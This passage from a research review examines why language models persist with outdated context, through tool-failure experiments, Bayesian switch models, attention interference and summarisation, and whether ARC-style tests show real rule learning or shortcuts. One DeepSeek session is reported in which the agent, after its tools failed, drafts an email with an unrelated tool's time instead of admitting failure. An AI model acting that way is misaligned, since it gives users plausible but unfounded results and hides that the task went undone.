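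Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied each session into three branches. In one, A started working again in place of B. In another, group C, which had never worked before, replaced B. In the third, B kept working, which makes this branch a control with the same history but no second change.

Ye's main score is a product. After each scheduled change point, one takes the share s of the agent's calls to the three groups that went to the working one, and multiplies these shares:

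Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

If 80 percent of the calls go to the working group after the first point and 50 percent after the second, Φ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The score therefore falls when an agent clings to a broken tool, but also when it calls a working tool and a broken one together. Ye reports separately how often the agent completed the request, which requires at least one call to the working group. The table gives Φ for 16 sessions per model, with the completion rate after the second change point in brackets:

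| Model | A works again | No second change | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 (100%) | 0.28 (98%) | 0.14 (87%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.41 (75%) | 0.82 (94%) | 0.38 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.45 (74%) | 0.64 (80%) | 0.15 (39%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.31 (99%) | 0.22 (100%) | 0.06 (60%) |

GPT-5.5 scored almost the same after the return to A as in the control, where nothing changed, so its low score doesn't indicate a failure to adapt. It often called several groups for one request, which lowered Φ but usually completed the request. But DeepSeek's Φ fell by half after the change. MiMo scored higher when A returned than in the control. The move to C was the hardest case, and completion fell below the control for every model.

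Every branch includes the first change, so the control does not remove that change's effect. Ye repeated the test in different agent software, with only four sessions per model. In that test, GPT-5.5 made 82 percent of its calls to the working group before any change and 46 percent after the first one. Its habit of trying several groups may therefore have been a reaction to that change, to guard against another failure.

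Missing the working group is strictly a perseverative error only if the agent had settled on the previous working group. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of its 16 sessions before C became the working group, and in those sessions it fell back on B whenever it missed C. MiMo had settled on B in only two sessions. Most of its failures came from never forming a stable preference, not from being unable to give one up.

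One DeepSeek session shows how persistence can go unnoticed. The agent had used A from the start and ignored the change to B. When C took over, it tried two tools from A, noted that all had failed, and drafted the email with a time a time-zone tool had happened to return. It did the same for the rest of that stretch. Because the agent always had something plausible to send, a failed call gave it little reason to search for another tool. A task it could not finish without a working tool would test more strictly whether it can adapt.

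Unclear error messages do not seem to be the main cause. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, Ye replaced the bare failure signal with a message saying the tool was temporarily unavailable, and Φ hardly changed for either model.

Telling the agent what to do about a failure had a much larger effect on the same two models. Ye added an instruction to keep using whichever tool had succeeded most recently, switch groups as soon as it failed and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The last column of the table gives the share of turns on which the agent missed the working group after C took over:

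| Model | Φ without the instruction | Φ with it | Turns that missed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

Much of GPT-5.5's gain in Φ probably comes from the ban on mixing, which raises the score even if the agent is no better at noticing changes. The last column is better evidence of adaptation, and there both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek improved to never missing the working group. When C took over in one session with the instruction, DeepSeek tried a tool from B, then A, then C, and used only C from then on.

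The instruction is close to a written version of the flip-after-a-loss habit. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could follow it reliably, so they had failed earlier because they didn't adopt such a policy unprompted. Gemini and MiMo kept missing the working tools even when given the instruction.

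## Why earlier context keeps its influence, and what reduces it

If a model weighs its examples by Bayesian inference, how quickly it gives up an old task depends on the probability it assigns to a task change. If that probability is too low, the model may continue with the old task even though its inference is correct given that assumption. This could also explain why an agent keeps calling a broken tool.

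### How long a rational reader should hold on

Suppose a text may contain examples of an old task and a new one. The two tasks start out equally likely, and each example is four times as probable under its own task as under the other. A reader who assumes the whole text has a single task multiplies the odds in favour of the old task by four for every old-task example. After six of them, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. Each new-task example divides the odds by four, so this reader needs six to get back to even odds.

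Another reader thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the task switches before each example. This reader adjusts the odds for a possible switch before weighing the example:

new odds = r × [(1 − H) × o + H] / [H × o + (1 − H)]

Here o is the previous odds in favour of the old task, H is the chance of a switch, and r is 4 for an old-task example and ¼ for a new-task one. If H is 0, as it is for a reader who never expects a switch, the fraction reduces to o. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the same rule in logarithmic form for choices between two sources of noisy signals.

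After six old-task examples, the reader who expects switches has odds of about 142 to 1. When a new-task example arrives, the fraction is (0.98 × 142 + 0.02) / (0.02 × 142 + 0.98), or about 36.4, and a quarter of that is 9.1. One example has cut the odds from 142 to 1 to about 9 to 1. The table shows the probability that each reader gives the new task:

| New-task examples so far | Expects one task throughout | Expects a switch 1 time in 50 |
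|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The difference grows with the length of the history. However large o becomes, the fraction can't exceed (1 − H) / H, which is 49 here, so old evidence can never favor the old task by more than 49 to 1. With sixty old-task examples in the history, the reader who expects switches still gives the new task a probability of 0.68 after three new-task examples, while the other reader needs sixty new-task examples to return to even odds.

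A reader that expects switches is more easily misled by one odd example. If the task has not changed but an example happens to look like the new task, this reader's confidence in the old task drops from 0.993 to 0.90, while the other reader's barely moves. The best value of H is therefore the true rate of switching. Glaze and colleagues found that people adjust to that rate, though imperfectly. In one of their experiments, people judged which of two triangles had produced each star on a screen. The source switched more often in some blocks than in others, up to about half the time, and people relied less on earlier stars in the blocks with more switching.

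Both readers reason correctly from their assumptions. A model that persists with an old task may likewise be reasoning correctly from a wrong expectation about task switches, so persistence alone does not show that it can't switch.

### Networks trained with and without switches

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied persistence in small transformers that they trained from scratch on numbers instead of words. Each example had two inputs and an output. The output was a weighted sum of the inputs in a linear task, and of their squares in a quadratic task. The network had to work out the weights from the examples in its context. Each training sequence used only one function.

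At test time, the researchers put between 0 and 20 linear examples before between 0 and 20 quadratic ones, then asked the model for the output of a new quadratic item. They used 13 counts for each kind and ran 1,000 batches for every combination. With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Adding linear examples in front generally raised the error. More quadratic examples lowered it, but each one helped less than the one before. The same pattern appeared when quadratic examples came first.

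The order of training mattered too:

| Training order | Recovery after linear examples |
|---|---|
| Linear only, then quadratic only | Fastest |
| Linear only, then a mixture | In between |
| A random choice of task at every step | Slowest |

The network that recovered fastest was much worse at switching in the other direction, from quadratic to linear. It had spent the second half of its training on quadratic functions alone and had partly forgotten linear ones. Its fast recovery probably comes from a strong bias toward the task it was trained on last, not from a better ability to switch.

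None of these networks' training sequences contained a switch, so treating each sequence as a single task was correct for that data. The outputs also contained no noise, so once a sequence includes a few examples of each kind, no single linear or quadratic function fits them all. The experiment therefore shows what a trained network does with sequences that could not have occurred in its training. Rød and colleagues caution against reading the results as a measurement of large language models.

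Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the reverse of this experiment in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*. Each training sequence had 30 examples and changed from one linear function to another between the 10th and the 20th. In the test, the change came after the 12th. When the network had no information about the timing, its error rose to almost ten times its usual level at the switch, then fell back over the next several examples. Its errors closely followed those of a Bayesian calculation that averages over every possible switch point, so it did about as well as possible without knowing the timing.

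Expecting a switch also made the network less accurate before the change than a network that knew exactly when the change would come. In another version, the new weights were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed, and a network that knew the switch point used the old examples to predict the new function. It had learned how the old examples related to the new task, which is more useful than forgetting them.

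In an earlier study, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), Genewein, Delétang and colleagues found the same with simpler data. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers, on sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one changed without notice. The networks came close to the best possible predictor, and they learned the pattern of switches in their training data. When switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned to anticipate them perfectly. Their predictions were no longer optimal when the test sequences followed a different pattern.

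Together, these results suggest that models learn from training whether to expect switches, and that an ordinary transformer can learn this well. The 2026 experiments aren't directly comparable, however, because one changed the kind of function and the other changed only its weights. A better test would train two copies of the same network, one on sequences with switches and one on sequences without them, and give both the same test sequences.

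### Competing explanations in language models

Earlier context might keep influencing a language model's output because of expectations the model learned. Other possible explanations include old items competing with new ones for the model's attention, and the model copying the form of earlier answers.

The attention explanation is that outdated values draw weight away from the current one, because an attention head divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens in its context. Suppose a head gives the current value of some variable twenty times as much weight as any single outdated value. With two outdated values, the current one gets 20/22 of the weight, or 91 percent. With 99 outdated values, it gets 20/119, or 17 percent. *Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to standard attention having no mechanism for selectively suppressing old entries. A network could still learn to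 give the current value a much larger advantage, so accumulating outdated values makes retrieval harder without setting a fixed limit.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the streams of updates that Wang and Sun used. In one variation, they had the models first identify where in the text the answer would be. The models correctly placed it at the very end, but their accuracy did not improve. A wrong belief about the task therefore can't explain why they still retrieved old values.

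Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave similar streams to 39 models and asked for either the first or the latest value of each variable. With 300 values per variable, average accuracy was 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. Every model was better overall at recalling the first. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain more influence because more tokens come after them and can draw on them. They did not examine attention inside any model, and they acknowledge that this is an after-the-fact interpretation.

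One of the researchers' own results is evidence against a limit that all transformers share. On a scale where a perfect score is about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22. If attention automatically made old values override newer ones, Claude should also have shown a large gap. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since it accounted for 49 percent of the variation in scores for first values but only 6 percent for latest values, which was not statistically significant. The sizes of proprietary models are estimates. Differences in training are a plausible explanation, but the developers don't publish enough detail to check.

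A narrower explanation is that the model copies the format of its earlier answers. After giving six one-word answers, it may give a seventh even if the new task calls for a sentence. This explains some cases, such as the changes in answer length in Kawarada and colleagues' image experiments, but it can't explain the errors in the streams of updates. The entries there all have the same form, and the errors are in the values.

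The remaining explanation is that training text rarely changes task within a document, so models learn a low value of H. This is plausible for many kinds of text, but Genewein and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that documents often switch topic without an explicit marker. They don't measure how often this happens. Counting unmarked switches in a large collection of training text would help test the explanation, although the topic can change while the task stays the same, as when a news article moves from politics to sport.

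Wang and Sun's attempts to make models ignore old values offer some indirect evidence. Writing "forget all the previous updates" into the stream improved accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates per variable. Wrong answers then clustered among the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. Inserting a fake conversation boundary worked much better. The boundary consisted of a question about the current values, an invented reply from the assistant and a new user message introducing the remaining updates. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per variable as it normally did with 30 to 45.

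The old values were still in the context, where attention could reach them, but there was now evidence that one task had ended and another had begun. Conversations in training data contain many finished exchanges followed by a new request, and probably very few lists interrupted by an instruction to forget, which may be why only the boundary had a large effect. Still, the reset was far from complete. The boundary came 120 updates before the end, which leaves an average of only two or three updates for each of the 46 variables. A model that ignored everything before the boundary should have done about as well as it does with two or three values per variable, except on the few variables last updated before the boundary.

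Experiments could separate the explanations more directly:

| Explanation | Result that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Old items compete for attention | Errors grow with the number of similar old items, even when the model knows exactly where the current task or value begins |
| The model copies earlier formats | The loss disappears when both tasks require the same form of answer, or when the grader ignores form |
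| Training text rarely changes task | A copy of the same model, trained on text with more switches, recovers faster from the same prompts |

The existing evidence suggests that competition for attention best explains why models retrieve outdated values, and that a low expectation of switches best explains why they recover slowly after an unannounced rule change. The two effects can also add up, since a model that assigns a low probability to a switch may keep attending to old items.

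### Separate contexts for separate subtasks

The most direct way to reduce the influence of earlier context is to remove it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using small transformers that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and kept only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

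One network wrote all of its steps into a single growing text. The other opened a new context for every subtask, saw only that subtask while solving it, and passed just the answer back. Both had six layers and learned from the same worked solutions. The table shows how often they got the final answer right, where guessing a digit gives about 10 percent:

| Length of the worked solution, relative to the training limit | One growing context | Separate contexts |
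|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer only slightly larger than the one with separate contexts can read the whole text and still apply the same rule, so being able to represent the right rule was not enough. In further tests, they placed a misleading cue elsewhere in the text. The cue matched the answer during training but not during testing. The network with one growing context followed it in 70 to 99 percent of test cases, while the network with separate contexts had no access to the cue and remained 86 to 99.7 percent accurate.

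This is strong evidence that surrounding text can change what a network learns, and so can do harm before any switch takes place. It is weaker evidence about a finished language model, because these networks trained with separate contexts from the start, on solutions that already marked where each subtask began and ended. Giving a subtask its own context in an existing model removes the distraction but does not undo what the model learned from seeing whole texts.

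### Replacing the history with a summary

Isolation works less well when a later step needs something from an earlier one. Compaction is a compromise in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues in a new context that contains only the summary and the original task.

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including software repair, web-style research and customer service. They forced compaction at various lengths, in some cases after as few as 6,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, compaction changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Claude and between −3.3 and +4.4 points for GPT. For each model, accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

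They then went further and replaced the history after every single action:

| Model and test | Full history | Summary after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, software repair | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, command-line tasks | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software repair | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command-line tasks | 87.6% | 84.3% |

These models evidently don't need most of their history to finish a long job. But Belcak and colleagues did not test task switches. Every run had one overall goal, which the software repeated at the start of each new context. The small changes in accuracy might mean that old context does little harm in ordinary work of this kind. However, a benefit from removing distractions could have offset a loss of useful information.

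A fixed-length summary of a growing record will eventually have to leave something out. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records a long series of coin tosses and must later report one of them. They propose storing the full record outside the context and letting the agent look things up.

A summary can also carry over the interference from earlier context. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues, in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered questions about short stories. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent with one story in the context to about 75 percent with eight. Summarising the earlier stories did not prevent the fall, but dropping the oldest ones kept accuracy stable. Vicuna is a much weaker model than those in the compaction study, so its summaries may have been poor. For two unrelated tasks, it is still safest to drop the old task's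 context entirely, provided that the tasks can be identified as unrelated.

### A missing capacity or a missing setting

In isolation and compaction, a program or a user decides to remove the old text, so the model never has to detect a switch or set the old task aside. If the model then does well, the program may be supplying a capacity that the model lacks. Or the model may have the capacity and lack only the right setting, meaning an expectation or instruction that its existing weights can already act on.

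Adding information without removing any text is a better test of whether a model has an ability. If the model adapts after a hint, with no change to its weights, it already had the ability. In Ye's experiment, a written policy stopped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek from overlooking working tools, which points to a missing setting. Dudley and colleagues found similar evidence in an existing forecasting model for tables of numbers. They gave it disease data in which a policy change altered the course of an outbreak, and added each observation's distance from the change to the table. The error fell by about 25 percent for forecasts made shortly before the change, with no retraining.

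When clear information doesn't help, the model more likely lacks a capacity. The models that Wang and Sun tested could state that the answer was the last value, but could not reliably produce it when there were many old values. The fake boundary recovered part of the loss, so only some of the loss came from the setting. Claude Opus 4.5 shows that the capacity is missing from particular models, not from language models in general.

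Training on sequences with switches falls between the two cases. It changes the weights, so the untrained network did lack something, but the network may gain little more than a better value of H. Zeng and Wang's fine-tuned models got much better at detecting reversals in one game, and the networks of Genewein and colleagues did worse when the pattern of switches changed. A network that had learned to estimate the switch rate from the context would adapt to both rare and frequent switches, as people partly did in the triangle experiment.

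In all the tests of compaction, the software started a new context either when the text reached a certain length or after every action, regardless of what the text was about. The tests could be extended similarly by letting the model decide when to start a new context and what to carry over. Researchers could then count how often it started one at a real change of task.

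## Whether a model finds the intended rule or a shortcut

In card sorting, the player only has to choose among number, colour and shape. In many other problems, the solver has no such list and must work out from a few examples what kind of rule connects them. Several rules may fit. A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer on the test items but isn't the rule the test's designers meant to measure. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well and still fail on the next case.

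### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The best-known tests of this ability come from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The better measure is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two people play a card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, they have the same skill, but the first learned it far more efficiently. In rough form:

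efficiency = skill gained / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure also gives more credit for tasks that differ more from what the learner has already met.

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so knowing many facts should not help. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour.

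Here is a small puzzle of this type. The solver sees the answers to the first three rows and has to supply the rest:

| Row of colours | Rule: take the middle cell | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 1 4 1 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 3 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 6 2 (test) | 6 | 6 |
| 4 8 6 (second test) | 8 | 6 |

The shortcut is to find the colours that occur least often and pick the one with the second-smallest digit, or the only one if there is just one. It fits all three examples and the first test, but fails the second. It also treats the digits as quantities, placing green between red and yellow, although the digits are arbitrary labels and a person looking at the coloured squares would see no such order.

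### The rules that models state

Claude Sonnet 4 gave this shortcut for a similar puzzle, and its answer was correct. The example comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which asked three reasoning models for both a rule and an answer on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The models could run code. The researchers classed a rule as a shortcut if it fitted the examples but missed the intended idea, and as wrong if it did not fit the examples. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 85 percent of a sample.

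The last three columns of the table are shares of each solver's correct answers:

| Solver and format | Correct answers | Intended rule | Shortcut | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
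| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

When given the tasks as text, o3 matched people's accuracy, but 27 percent of its correct answers came with a shortcut or a wrong rule, compared with 7 percent of people's. The human figure is less certain because the rules for another 19 percent of people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, the total would be 26 percent, about the same as for o3. People also saw the tasks as pictures, which contain no digits to exploit, and nobody has tested people on the text version.

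When o3 stated a shortcut instead of the intended rule, it was more likely to answer wrongly, as we would expect if its generality is spurious. The figures for right and wrong answers together show that o3 was correct on about 96 percent of the text puzzles for which it stated the intended rule, and on about 55 percent of those for which it stated a shortcut. More than half of the rules it stated for its wrong answers fitted every example but failed on the test grid.

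On the text puzzles, o3 scored 21 points higher than Claude, although each model stated the intended rule for about 57 percent of them. About half of o3's lead came from shortcuts that happened to work, and the rest came from applying the intended rule more reliably.

When the puzzles are shown as images, accuracy understates how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but solved only 29.2 percent, and Gemini stated it for 23.5 percent but solved only 5.8 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

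Some of the shortcuts would clearly fail elsewhere. For instance, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one whose cells were most thinly spread. Other shortcuts are more reasonable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid, which is close to a definition of being outside, even if a person would not put it that way. Beger and colleagues say they regard such rules as different from the intended ones, not as incorrect, so the shortcut column probably overstates how many rules were fragile.

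A model might also solve a puzzle one way and then write down a different rule, a problem with any report a model gives about itself. To check for this, the researchers compared each stated rule with the grid the model had produced, and the two matched in 92 to 98 percent of cases. The matches on wrong answers are the most convincing, because a rule made up afterwards to sound right would usually give the correct grid instead of the model's wrong one. But the check can't distinguish between rules that give the same grid. A stronger test would use the stated rule to predict the model's answers to new puzzles for which the rival rules give different answers.

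When each model attempted 48 text puzzles three times, its stated rule fell into the same category in all three attempts for only 54 to 56 percent of the puzzles. A stated rule is therefore evidence only about the attempt in which the model gave it.

### Altered alphabets and altered symbols

An older dispute about shortcuts concerns letter-string analogies. In one such problem, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) found that GPT-3 solved such problems about as well as people.

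The alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in any training text, so critics altered it. Suppose "e" and "m" change places, which gives the order a b c d m f g h i j k l e n. Now "a b c d" changes to "a b c m", and "i j k l" should change to "i j k e". A model that recites the ordinary alphabet will still answer "i j k m". Hodel and West (2023) and Lewis and Mitchell (2025) tested variations of the original problems, and, as Beger and colleagues summarise the results, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had trouble with changes that did not affect people. (Melanie Mitchell is also one of Beger's co-authors.)

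In a reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that an altered alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models did this badly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with analogy. Webb and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the altered problems about as well as people. This weakens the claim that GPT-4 could not recognize the analogy. But the original claim was about what a language model does unaided, and people solved the problems without running code.

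A later experiment avoids the counting problem. Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC-AGI puzzles in the usual digits and again with a symbol in place of each digit, such as "&" for 2, keeping the grids and rules the same. Average accuracy over two runs fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23 to 15 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They concluded that training had fitted the model to the digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read as a grid, so training may not explain the whole drop. Either way, GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it could solve with digits, so the familiar format accounts for only part of its success.

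### From under 1 percent to saturation

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent and the best competition entry scored 24 percent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December, four competition teams passed 85 percent with programs that ran offline, and the winner scored 91.25 percent.

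ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the controls and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a score based on efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model in a actions, the model's score for that level is:

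level score = (h / a)²

A model that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the weights run from 1 to 5. A model that matches people on the first three levels and fails the other two scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 percent.

The foundation says that people can solve every game. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would finish them all.

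| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The figure for Fable comes from Faisal's account of the December results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) had given 79 percent in November.

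The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Neither setup gives the model hints about the games.

Astra's 100 percent therefore suggests that it lost 30 points on the standard setup mainly because it lost track of its own work, not because it couldn't find the rules. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest the same. Its score on the standard setup ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning level, including "none".

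The adapted setup works the same way for every game, so the model deserves the credit for finding the rules. Software designed for particular games is different. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one such handmade program raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. Much of the ability in that case came from the program's designers.

### What practice on the format could explain

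GPT-6 Astra was also more efficient than people by the test's measure. On the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

But counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the game, while the denominator in Chollet's formula also includes what the player knew and had practised beforehand. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a passage in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched digits to ARC's colours, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours.

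According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.5 had scored close to that a year earlier, though possibly on different puzzles. A network that small has little general knowledge, so a score in this range does not require broad ability and might come from specialised training.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Memory of particular games therefore cannot explain the high scores, but practice on the genre still could. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format became public. Its gains were much smaller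 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The model did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

The models' success is still informative if they practised on similar games, because a model that has practised on thousands of games must still discover the rules of the next one. The people in the comparison had presumably played video games before too. Saturation is good evidence that the best models can infer unfamiliar rules from a few observations within this format. It is weaker evidence that the models learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's sense, because nobody outside the companies knows how much the models practised. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and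 definite goals, unlike most of the world. A good further test would be to give each model, as soon as it is ready, a new kind of task that developers have not seen or trained on.

### Why correct answers never single out one rule

Even a perfect score on such a test would leave other rules open. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, make this point with an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57, and now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic asks what makes this right. Perhaps "plus" has meant "quus" all along:

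x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past sums fit both operations, so those sums alone do not justify answering 125 instead of 5. More examples do not help, because the sceptic can raise the threshold past them. Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models, with the training text, or any finite set of test questions, in place of the past sums.

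Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that the model may have acquired a general disposition to add, which covers new numbers too. The sceptic then asks how anyone knows that it is a disposition to add and not to "quadd". Another reply is that the network's design may favour the right rule. They answer that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, but this does not show that it can learn rules by itself. A third reply is Kripke's own solution, that a community settles which answers are correct by continually correcting its members. They answer that a model in a test faces only a fixed list of answers.

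That last difference comes from the test more than from the model, since users and developers correct models all the time. The larger problem is that Kripke's argument was about people. If finite evidence cannot show that a model means addition, it cannot show that a child or a mathematician does either, so the argument is no reason to trust people's grasp of rules more than a model's.

A test cannot rule out every possible alternative to the intended rule, but it can rule out particular ones, as the last row of the colour puzzle does. The alternatives most worth testing are those that training makes likely, such as a method that works only for numbers of familiar length. Barman and colleagues found something like this when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on sums of up to 15 digits. The model correctly answered 94.4 percent of new sums within that range, 0.1 percent of those with one or two more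 digits, and none with three or four more.

Qwen3-0.6B, trained on sums of up to 20 digits, also scored zero on longer ones at first. But when researchers gave it a clearer way to track each digit's column, it scored 72.9 percent with one or two extra digits and 34.2 percent with three or four. Its initial failure therefore came partly from difficulty lining up the digits rather than from a missing rule.

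### Tests of abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues argue that two abilities let a learner go beyond the examples: abstraction, which they test as replacing particular numbers with variables, and recursion, which is applying a procedure again to its own result. They tested ten open models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion weights, with the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode turned off.

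The abstraction test used 214 pairs of word problems. In one, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model is given the variables a, b, c and d in place of these numbers and must produce the formula (a − b − c) × d. It then applies its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

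Qwen3-32B solved 91.6 percent of the second problems directly and 86.9 percent using its own formula. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2 percent directly and 72.0 percent using its formula. The two models were almost equally accurate when solving directly, but they differed considerably in how well they formed and used an abstraction. When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with its formula fell to 43.5 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 percent.

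These drops are weak evidence about abstraction, because the formulas remained mostly correct and the errors came from arithmetic on very long numbers. Llama still produced the right formula more than 85 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B did about as well, at 45.3 percent, when it had the same list of quantities but no formula.

In a geometry test, models received the rule and had to determine whether, for example, three points lay on one line. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The OLMo model with 32 billion weights answered 57.4 percent correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6 percent. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0 percent correctly, nearly always with a sound derivation.

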